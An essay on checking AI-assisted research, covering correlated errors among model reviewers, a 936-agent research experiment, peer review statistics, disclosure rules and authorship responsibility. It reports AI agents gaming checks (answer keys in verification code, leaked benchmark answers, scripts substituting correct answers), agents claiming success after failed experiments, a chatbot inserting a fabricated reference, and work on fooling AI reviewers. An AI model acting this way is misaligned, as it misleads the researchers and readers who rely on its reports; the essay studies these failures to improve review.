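A proof about a system covers a model of it, and somebody has to establish that the model matches the real system. *Bitcoin’s 21 Million Limit Doesn’t Enforce Itself*, an article in the newsletter In Bitcoin We Trust, describes an attempt to formalise parts of Bitcoin's rules in Lean. The engineer, Keagan McClelland, found that a reasonable-looking assumption in the first model did not match how the software behaved. McClelland has since run the model and the real software on the same 100,000 generated inputs without a disagreement. These tests are evidence that the two match but do not prove it, and they cover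 only some of the rules for transactions.

Most empirical research has no such checker because its claims do not follow from axioms and definitions. Lean could confirm that the cherry-tree study uses a correct formula for fitting a line. It could also confirm that the weights in a meta-analysis add up to one, even if someone had entered a standard error as a standard deviation. But the finding that cherry trees flower 3.6 days earlier per degree depends on what thermometers and observers recorded, and on whether someone who knows both thinks the records are good enough.

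## Having results reviewed by models and by people

Outside mathematics, somebody has to judge whether the evidence supports the result. Any one reviewer will miss some errors, so a careful researcher adds another. The second reviewer helps much less if both overlook the same things.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers of the cherry-tree report each miss 20% of its errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If each misses a share *q* and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

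*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. For a report with 100 errors, the average results would be:

| Correlation | Missed by both | Caught only by the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

A weaker second reviewer can therefore be the better choice. One who misses 40% of errors, but independently of the first reviewer, leaves 8 of the 100 undetected, while one who misses only 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's, leaves 12.

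Adding more reviewers of the same kind may achieve very little. For example, two reviewers' misses could have a correlation of 0.5 because neither can detect a particular ninth of the errors and each misses a tenth of the rest by chance. A third such reviewer then lowers the share of errors that everyone misses from 12% to 11.2%, and no number of reviewers can bring it below 11.1%. If the reviewers can't detect those errors because they lack some information, such as a weather station's history, the team has to supply it.

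A team can estimate how often two reviewers miss the same errors by planting errors in a draft. Suppose it plants 20 and each reviewer misses four. If their misses were independent, they would have about one in common, so three in common would suggest that the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make both reviewers look better than they are.

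### How far models share errors

A reviewing model from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although they had no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to share more errors.

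*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap may come from weaker models outvoting the best one. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so a dissenting answer that a vote would discard can still be correct. A pipeline can therefore send questions on which models disagree to a person for review.

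*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, higher than the 0.5 in the example above. It cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for people. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates how much the models share misconceptions, because some errors in forecasting are unavoidable. If two forecasters correctly put an event at 70% and it does not happen, they have the same error although neither misunderstood anything. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions.

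*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) gives more direct evidence about reviewing, though it concerns harmful content and not research. Two people labelled 200 responses that an automated safety judge had scored, and found ten harmful ones that the judge had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten, the same one. Among the responses the first judge was unsure about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful ones but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones.

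A second model may therefore help most in cases where the first has low confidence. But ten high-confidence misses are a small sample, and the two people disagreed on 29 of the 200 labels, so a few of the ten may be debatable.

Models may also favour their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. When they trained models to recognise their own text better, the bias grew. Those models are now old, and the evidence from newer ones, such as the second judge in the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, is less clear. Using a judge and a writing model from different developers is still an easy precaution.

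### 936 agents on one server

The broadest test so far of agents checking one another's research ran for 12 weeks between August and November 2026. alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints, organised it with researchers from MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and other institutions, and alphaXiv's Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall led it. Maier (2026) describes the study in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

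The experiment began with one laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35. People at each laboratory supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models. The agents published 936 studies on a shared server, with code and data, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. Most of the experiments trained or examined fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

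In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected themselves before publication, 32 times in total and often within hours of announcing a result. Times Higher Education quotes one agent that retracted its headline finding at once, saying this was "the kind of thing that should not sit unshared". The laboratories gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and agents then cited both equally often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

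Other agents recalculated headline findings from the saved output and reproduced every claim they tested. In *Into the Unknown*, by contrast, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 of 135 papers. The ledger is a likely reason for the difference, although the projects also set different tasks and checked them differently.

The agents were much worse at interpreting their numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% presented the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that no effect existed. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so that conclusion does not follow. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by limits on how often they could call a model, and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

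### When reviewers ran the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as authors, editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Most of the study's findings about reviewing come from this journal.

When the referees stopped because their credits had run out, the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each:

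- A program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

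Referees who read only the text did much worse. They raised the right objection to 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they also raised it to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which stated the limitation. An objection therefore gave almost no information about whether the problem remained, and the editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

This fits the earlier finding by Luo and colleagues that a model judge was right 51% of the time from the paper alone and 74% with the logs and code. The alphaXiv team also ran a simple sanity check, testing 21 configurations of text-only judges on papers with scrambled words, and all 21 failed it.

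A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that the agents had deposited:

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |
| All | 276 | 101 (37%) |

These counts show that the referees were good at suggesting things to test. About half of the major criticisms changed the main conclusion, but the referees' text did not show which ones would. The counts do not give the share of papers that were wrong, because one paper can receive several criticisms.

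The labels were also unreliable, since a team that tested only the criticisms labelled major would have missed 24 of the 101 that overturned a conclusion. Scripts can be wrong too, so a person should read any script that reverses an important result.

### Agent papers and human papers

The alphaXiv team compared 202 agent papers with matched preprints that people had posted in the same months. Two Gemini models scored the texts out of 10 without seeing the authors' names. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the averages:

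| Quality | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' large lead in rigour is less impressive than it looks. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The scores also came from judges that read only text, and the study had found such judges untrustworthy. An agent that has learned to describe controls and caveats at length could score well with such a judge even if its code contained an answer key.

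Another comparison, of 125 agent studies with 166 human papers accepted at major conferences, gives a clearer picture of novelty. All of them were about continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest baseline appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there.

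This comparison favours people, because conferences select for new methods and nobody had filtered the agent studies similarly. The selection could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it. In separate trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an approach that led early instead of trying others.

The design has other limits. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* notes that all the research was computational and that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened. Code and data were available for every study, so checking results by running the code was unusually easy. A reviewer of an ecology field study can rerun the statistics but can't collect that season's data again. The agents also relied heavily on one family of models, so they shared blind spots that more discussion among them would not necessarily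 have exposed.

### Judging research proposals

A proposal has no code to run, so its reviewer depends on judgement alone. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores.

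The researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair of researchers only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 65 to 76 comparisons in each group, that rise could be due to chance. On the 92 selected pairs, the estimated agreement was 77%.

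The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs. Almost every other model scored within the range expected from guessing (for 92 pairs, about ten points either side of 50%). Baig and colleagues identified two causes of the low scores. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to. When they weren't shown that question, they scored 17 points higher on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

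Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents, but both scored near chance on this test of judgement. The test has only 92 pairs, which is too few to rank the models reliably.

*TASTE* measures agreement with a small group of people, so a model with excellent but unusual judgement would fail. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. Even so, researchers have no good reason yet to trust a model to pick the most promising of several plans. Anyone who tries it should show the model each pair of plans in both orders and discard any preference that changes.

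### What human reviewers miss

Human reviewers disagree about finished papers too. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so random decisions would have differed on about 39%. The committees agreed more often than chance, but each rejected about half of what the other had accepted.

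The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with about a tenth of all submissions. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and the organisers estimated that about half the list of accepted papers would change if they ran the process again.

These experiments show that one favourable decision is weak evidence that a paper is good. This also applies to the workshop paper by The AI Scientist that scored above the average acceptance threshold. The experiments do not show how many factual errors reviewers miss, because they measured decisions about merit, which partly depend on taste.

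Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The participants were judging answers to test questions, and a specialist reviewing work in their own field may be harder to mislead. But specialists also review papers outside their narrow expertise, and a model can write confidently about those subjects too.

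As a precaution, a reviewer could write down roughly what effect they expect, and what would make them doubt it, before opening the cherry-tree draft. They could then look at the plot and the results table and read the text last, because a surprising number is easier to notice before a paragraph has explained it.

Careful review takes a lot of time, and a paper that a pipeline produces overnight can easily take its reviewers a week. At the planned pace, the researchers in *TASTE* spent about 90 hours scoring and discussing 135 short proposals. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team behind the shadow evaluations spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs.

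Organisers have tried to save some of this time by having models review submissions first. At Agents4Science, the conference for papers by AI authors, AI reviewers reduced 315 submissions to 80, and human reviewers then helped to choose the final 48 (Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*). This works if the main aim is to find enough good papers. It offers less protection against bad ones, since an author can learn what the models rate highly. One of the conference's three award-winning papers examined whether an agent could fool AI reviewers with bad papers.

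The new Alignment Journal also combines models with people. It uses models to help with the workflow, pays its reviewers, and publishes their names and summaries of their reviews (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). Paying reviewers at least recognises that checking is work, but the journal has only just opened for submissions, so there are no results to judge it by.

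### How large a spot check needs to be

When nobody has time to check every claim, a random sample can put a limit on the error rate. Suppose a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen claims from a large collection and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

An error rate of nearly 5% is therefore still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of claims checked. If each claim takes eight minutes, as in the example for the cherry report, the time adds up quickly:

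| Claims checked, all correct | Error rate could still be | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 60 | 4.9% | 8 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 40 hours |

If the reviewer finds one error among the 60, the limit rises to about 7.7%. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer misses a fifth of errors and finds none in the sample, they can conclude only that the rate is below about 6.1%.

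Checking 60 claims tells the reviewer more when the report is short, because the sample covers much of it. If a report contains 100 claims and 60 chosen at random are all correct, the reviewer can conclude, at the same confidence level, that at most three of the other 40 are wrong.

If a reviewer checks only a sample of the claims, the sample has to be random. A reviewer who picks claims that look interesting or easy to verify learns little about the rest. A script can number the claims and draw the sample after the draft is final, so neither the writing model nor the reviewer can influence it.

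A single error can ruin a result even when the error rate is low, as the wrong standard deviation did in a meta-analysis whose other 119 entries were correct. The reviewer should check every number behind the main conclusion and use the random sample for everything else. If the sample turns up an error, finding its cause matters more than correcting it, because a wrong unit in one sentence may come from a mislabelled column that affects 30 other sentences.

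### Combining scripts, models and specialists

Scripts, models and specialists tend to miss different things, so a review can use all three. For the cherry study, the division of work might look like this:

| Reviewer | What they receive | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | Raw data, code, logs, final draft | Numbers that do not match, missing rows, failed known-answer tests |
| A model from another developer | Specification, code and raw output, without the writing model's notes | Possible faults, each with a test that could confirm it |
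| A specialist | Plots, main claims, test results, unresolved disagreements | Whether the comparison answers the question and what else could explain the result |

The scripts should run first, because they use few resources and a specialist's time is wasted on a draft whose numbers are about to change. The reviewing model then suggests faults. It should include a test with each criticism, because the referees in the alphaXiv study were good at proposing things to check. The pipeline should run the tests for both minor and major criticisms in a copy of the project that the writing agent cannot edit.

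Some criticisms can't be tested, such as that the result is trivial or the cities are a poor choice. These go to the specialist, as does any point on which the models disagree, because a vote would discard a correct objection that only one model raised. The specialist should record an opinion before reading the model's review, because reading it first may lead them to repeat the model's mistakes.

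The order is an inference from the studies above, none of which tested the full combination. A small exploratory project may need only the scripts and a quick look by someone who knows the subject. A result that will influence medical treatment or public spending needs all three, and probably a specialist from outside the team.

In the cherry study, the reviewing model might flag code that appears to match flowering dates with the wrong year's temperatures. A script can confirm or rule this out in seconds. The specialist might ask whether the apparent warming in one city is real or comes from its weather station's move. If the files don't mention the move, neither the scripts nor a second model is likely to identify this possibility.

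## Recording AI's part and deciding who is responsible

Someone has to answer for a report once it is public, even if a specialist has approved it. That can be difficult, as Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for health care at Columbia University, learned when he used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, that he had checked every citation because he knew chatbots invent sources. The journal's editor later queried a reference to a paper that did not exist. The chatbot had inserted it, and Topaz had missed it.

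The reference had by then passed several layers of peer review, CBS News reported in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. "I felt deeply embarrassed," Topaz told Bove (2026) in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*. The experience led him to start the *Lancet* audit of fabricated references.

It is unclear from these accounts whether Topaz last checked the list before or after the chatbot's last edit. If he checked it before, he submitted a different list from the one he had checked, and a script comparing the two would have shown the extra entry. If he checked it after, he overlooked a reference that looked right, and only a search for the paper itself would have exposed it.

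Topaz had a duty to the journal to check the final file. The developer could have made the chatbot list its changes, and the journal could have looked up every reference before sending the manuscript to referees. Current rules place nearly all of the responsibility on the author.

### What authors have to disclose

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors must state at submission whether they used AI and describe how, in both the cover letter and the relevant part of the paper. A chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality.

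The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, had reached the same conclusion three years earlier. COPE (2023) adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences.

The table compares these rules with others. The Royal Society's rules come from its *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*, and the last row covers the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

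| Body | What authors disclose | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Whether and how they used AI | Correction, or in some circumstances a finding of misconduct for hiding it |
| COPE | Which tool they used and how, in the methods or a similar section | Liability for any breach of publication ethics, even in parts a tool wrote |
| Royal Society | Which elements AI generated, in a published statement | Editors and reviewers judge whether the use was appropriate |
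| arXiv | Any significant use | A one-year ban for output that the authors plainly did not check |
| ICLR 2026 | Any use of a language model | Rejection without review |

Public bodies have issued guidance too. In its non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research, the European Commission holds researchers responsible for their output and asks them to name the tools they used substantially. It also advises funders to ask applicants for the same information. The US National Institutes of Health went further in 2025, announcing that it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicants' original ideas. If it discovers such use after awarding a grant, it can stop the funding and refer the case for a misconduct investigation.

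Disclosure would have helped very little in Topaz's case. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* treats help with spelling and grammar as generally acceptable if authors still check their content. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* says users should name the tool and its purpose. "We used a chatbot to improve the language" would have honestly met that requirement but would not have led anyone to the false reference, because Topaz did not know the tool had done anything else.

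Many authors who use AI don't disclose it. Bove cites a study by a US medical journal that found AI-generated text in 36% of its papers, although only 9% of researchers had disclosed using AI when asked. If both figures describe the same papers, at least three quarters of those with AI text did not disclose it. Detectors make mistakes, so the true share may differ, but such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

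Part of the problem is that authors gain little from disclosing AI use and may fear that editors will think less of the work. Unclear rules make it worse. Knowledgespeak's *Global Reporting Standard for AI disclosure in research consultation opens* reports that the publishers' association STM proposed a classification of AI uses in September 2025 because practices differed between fields and regions, and that a consultation on a global standard has followed. Journals also need figures on compliance to know whether their rules have any effect. The European Association of Science Editors' *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) also advises journals to monitor whether authors follow their AI policies and to publish regular reports on breaches.

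### arXiv's sanctions

arXiv penalises unchecked output even when the authors have disclosed their use of AI. Everyone who signs a paper there takes full responsibility for all of it, however they produced it. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired the server's computer science section, set out the penalty for submissions with "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody had checked a model's output. Research Information gives it as a one-year ban, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will post them.

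Dietterich's examples, as quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and remarks that a model left in the text, such as a note telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers. One offence is enough for the penalty. A section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv applies the second part of the penalty, the requirement for peer-reviewed work, only in some cases and usually drops it after three such papers.

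If Topaz had posted his manuscript on arXiv, the false reference could have got him banned from the site for a year. Dietterich's reason for the rule is that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". That conclusion would have been too harsh here, since Topaz had at least tried to check his other references. But a volunteer moderator can't tell from the paper alone whether a careful author missed one reference or a careless one read none of them, and has no time to find out.

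The rule also catches only carelessness that leaves visible traces. It will miss an author who deletes the model's stray remarks but keeps a method section that does not match the code. Research-integrity specialists quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. arXiv uses a detection algorithm and takes complaints from readers. Sigurðsson says the hard part is testing and deploying new tools, because tools soon go out of date.

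Co-authors usually share the penalty if they agreed to be listed. arXiv makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members. The collaboration would identify whoever posted the paper without clearance and impose the main sanction, and arXiv might then suspend that person too. This is sensible because most members could not have prevented the mistake. But a statistician on a team of ten who never saw the final bibliography may not have been able to prevent it either, and the exception doesn't cover them.

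Gault (2026) reports that since October arXiv has also limited each author to two new papers per month and three active submissions at a time. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Dietterich blames a relatively small group of authors who submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time.

arXiv received 42,000 papers in October despite limiting authors to two submissions a month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 1,355 a day, barely more than September's 1,345. One month is too short to judge the cap. Its main purpose is to share moderators' time fairly, but it also gives anyone running a pipeline less reason to generate ten papers a month and more time to check the two they can submit.

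### An AI system as first author

Agents4Science 2025 turned the usual authorship rule around by requiring an AI system as first author. It also required a much more detailed disclosure than most journals do. Authors filled in a checklist that graded AI's share of each research stage from A (at least 95% human) to D (at least 95% AI). Trehan and Chopra reproduce the entries for their accepted paper:

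| Stage | Grade | What people did, according to the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Developing hypotheses | C (50–95% AI) | Defined the initial area of search |
| Designing experiments | D | Gave high-level approval |
| Running and analysing them | D | Supplied access tokens |
| Writing | D | Did a final "sanity check" and minor copy-editing |

A reader learns far more from this than from a sentence in the acknowledgements, but the percentages can still mislead. People also toned down this paper's claims while editing it. Such an edit may change only a few words, so it fits within a 5% human share, but it can determine whether the paper is accurate.

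The checklist also records only who did the work, not who checked it. Two papers could both get a D for analysis even if one paper's authors read every line of the code and the other's never opened it. Topaz's manuscript contained the false reference even though it would presumably have received an A for writing, since he wrote it and used the chatbot only for polishing. A record meant to help assign responsibility therefore needs a column for checks.

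### When nobody can vouch for the whole

The ban on AI authors assumes that human authors can take responsibility for a paper. Philosophers questioned this assumption decades ago. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors that measured the lifetime of a kind of subatomic particle. No single author could have done all the work, and many could not have justified the steps others took.

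Hardwig thought that anyone who accepts research by such authors as knowledge has to accept one of two conclusions. Suppose Ann has good evidence for a result, and Ben cannot follow it but has good reason to believe that she has it. If Ben can know the result, then a person can know something without having the evidence for it. If he cannot, then in a project where everyone is in Ben's position about some part, only the group knows the result.

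*The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) returns to Ben's reasons for believing the result. Since Ben cannot assess the evidence, those reasons must include trust that Ann is honest, competent and careful, and that she recognises the limits of what she knows.

Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla pointed out in *Accountability and values in radically collaborative research* (2014) that specialists make many choices that depend partly on values, such as how much evidence they need before discarding a measurement. In the cherry study, an ecologist might drop every doubtful flowering date to avoid reporting an effect that isn't there, while a statistician might keep doubtful temperatures to avoid missing a real one. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting estimate rests on a mixture of standards that nobody chose, and nobody can defend it as a whole unless someone oversees these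 decisions.

The proposed remedy is a model of the collaboration that sets out how its members' judgements and interests combine to produce the result. It would go beyond a list of authors or a description of the method and show that the ecologist and the statistician were trying to avoid opposite mistakes.

With an AI pipeline, this problem also arises in projects with only one human author. If an agent chose the cities, the averaging method and the rule for doubtful records, the author may be unable to explain those choices. A trace log helps if it records the choices and the alternatives.

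### The case for changing authorship

COPE excludes AI from authorship because it cannot take responsibility, by which COPE seems to mean being answerable for the paper. Levy (2024) agrees that AI cannot be answerable in this sense, but points out that the sciences do not require this of human authors either. That leaves journals with three options: drop responsibility as a criterion, keep it and substantially change how they treat human authors, or require each author to take responsibility only for their own intellectual contribution.

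COPE has a good reply, because an author can be responsible for a paper without being able to defend every step. ICMJE's general authorship criteria require authors to agree to help ensure that questions about any part of the work are properly investigated and answered. Authors should also know which co-authors are responsible for which parts. A physicist in a collaboration of 3,000 can make and keep that promise. A chatbot can generate the same words, but nobody can hold it to them two years later, when the company may have withdrawn the model.

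Levy's third option does not clearly help AI either. If every contribution needs someone responsible for it, a person still has to take responsibility for the model's contribution.

Other critics want to separate the functions of authorship. *Against Authorship* distinguishes five, including giving credit for an intellectual achievement and identifying a speaker who takes responsibility for its claims. As research becomes more collaborative, these functions apply to different people. *Authorship and justice* (2021) argues that ICMJE's criteria are unjust because they rank intellectual contributions above other kinds, although there is usually no common scale for comparing them.

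Language models widen this gap between credit and responsibility. The Ethics Blog notes that a model can contribute significantly by raising objections to a researcher's reasoning, even if none of its text appears in the paper. *Doing ethics with AI* (Earp, 2025) explores cases in which a model's role resembles that of a "junior author".

Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, calls the worry about "authorless" essays a pseudo-problem. Schuklenk argues that policing how authors produced a manuscript takes editors away from the one job they can do reasonably well. Schuklenk also describes authors who submit two or three full-length manuscripts a week on a wide range of topics, some of whom admit to drafting with AI and some of whom don't.

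Schuklenk is right that an editor usually cannot find out how a text was written, which is a good reason to stop trying to detect AI prose. Empirical papers still need to disclose AI use because, unlike an ethics essay, they do not present their whole argument on the page. A results table, for example, does not show how the code handled missing years. Readers who know that an agent wrote the analysis can check the code for silent failures.

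### How far a model resembles a co-author

A lead author often relies on work they could not have done or fully checked, whether it comes from a specialist or a model. Hardwig's conditions for trust help show where the two cases differ.

Competence is the easiest to compare between a model and a colleague. A team can test a model on hundreds of questions with known answers, which no colleague would tolerate, so it may have better evidence of the model's competence than of a new collaborator's. How well each recognises its limits is harder to compare. Trehan and Chopra's agents reported success after experiments that had plainly failed, and a colleague who did that repeatedly would lose the team's trust.

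People are honest and careful partly because they have something to lose. An author who invents results risks a career, so readers have a reason to believe authors whose work nobody has checked. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that this deterrent is weaker for AI agents, because an operator can copy or replace an agent or run it under another identity. Banning the agent would therefore achieve little. Törnberg concludes that identifiable people or organisations who operate the agents have to be held accountable, supported by records of what the agents did and which models they used.

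If a reader asks why the cherry study left out a city, a human co-author may remember the reason, if imperfectly. A model in a new session has no memory of the decision. It can read the files and produce a plausible reason, but this may not be the one that led to the choice, so the log has to record the actual reason.

A fault in a popular AI tool can affect thousands of papers in the same month, whereas a careless statistician damages only the papers they work on. But the company that makes the tool can correct the fault for all its users at once.

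Some human co-authors cannot be sanctioned either. Journals publish papers by people who died before publication, and readers accept this because the surviving authors answer for the dead colleague's part. Similarly, a team can reasonably use a model's contribution, even though nobody can punish or question the model, as long as a living person has agreed to answer for it.

### Full responsibility for everyone who signs

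ICMJE, COPE and arXiv all place responsibility mainly on the people who sign a paper. This rule is simple and gives readers someone to contact. In the opening case, it makes Topaz responsible for the reference even though he neither wrote it nor knew about it.

Topaz had to answer the editor's question and correct the manuscript even if he had done nothing wrong. That may seem unfair, since he took more care than many authors do, but being responsible is not the same as being to blame. Any punishment should depend on how careful he was. ICMJE allows for this by treating nondisclosure as misconduct only in some circumstances. arXiv bases its ban on the evidence in the paper, so an author's care can count only through an appeal, if at all.

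A more practical difficulty is that one person may not have time to check everything a pipeline produces. But authors don't have to submit a report as fast as software can write it. They can delay submission, narrow the report, or clearly label the parts they haven't checked.

When everyone is responsible, each author may also assume that another has done the checking. Suppose five co-authors each have a 30% chance of checking the references. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one checks them is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A single named person who checks them 90% of the time is more reliable and saves the others the work.

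### A named guarantor for each stage

In 1997, Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed that medical papers replace authors with contributors, whose parts in the work readers could see, and guarantors, who would answer for the whole. A pipeline could have a guarantor for each stage, so that one person answers for the search, another for the code and another for the text. Specialists could then promise to have checked work they understand. arXiv or a university would also have a better basis for deciding whom to sanction than the full list of authors.

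The opening case shows a weakness in dividing responsibility this way. Suppose a colleague of Topaz's had been guarantor for the references and had checked them all before the chatbot polished the text and added the false one. The colleague could truthfully say that the list was correct when checked, and the person in charge of the language could say that the prose had improved, but neither would have caught the false reference.

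One more guarantor can answer for the final file and compare it with the versions that the others approved, to catch any later changes. A script can list every changed reference and number, so this need not take long. The final guarantor does not have to understand the statistics to confirm that the abstract still gives the approved estimate. A person working alone will hold all these roles, but the list of roles can still remind them to check the file after each change.

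Giving each stage its own guarantor does not solve the problem that Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla describe. The ecologist and the statistician could each defend their own stage even if the combined result made no sense. Someone still has to check whether the choices made at different stages fit together, and in a small study that should be the lead author.

### Duties on tool makers

The chatbot's developer was in the best position to prevent this error. When a user asks a tool to improve wording, the tool should not add a source without showing the change. It could lock the reference list during language editing, or mark each new entry and look it up.

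Dedicated academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit retrieve real papers and use ordinary code, rather than the language model, to verify each citation. Tay provides evidence that these safeguards work. In a test of 100 references from such tools, almost none were invented, though some had small errors in their details and some real papers were cited for claims they do not support.

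Developers can reasonably be required to make their tools show changes to a document and label unverified references, because they control how the tools edit and neither task requires judging the science. They can reasonably object to a duty to guarantee that all output is true, since they do not choose how people use a general-purpose chatbot and cannot ensure that every sentence it writes is correct. Responsibility for scientific instruments is divided in a similar way, with a thermometer's maker responsible for its stated accuracy and the researcher for placing it in the shade.

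Another objection is that authors may check references less carefully if a tool promises to verify them. Developers should therefore state exactly what the software checks, which may be only that the papers exist. Until developers accept such duties, a research team can impose them by choosing tools that show what they changed.

### Duties on journals and institutions

According to The Decoder, the *Lancet* audit's team recommends automated reference checks before peer review, integrity information in each article's metadata, screening of papers already published, and a separate category for fabricated references in research-integrity databases. The team followed its own advice on openness by disclosing that it had used Claude to write code and check grammar.

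Topaz considers the first measure the most urgent. He told Lin that the technology is ready and that the obstacles are cost and publishers' habits. Cleaning up old papers is harder, because no institution wants to take charge of it and researchers gain little from correcting their published work. At the time of the audit, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

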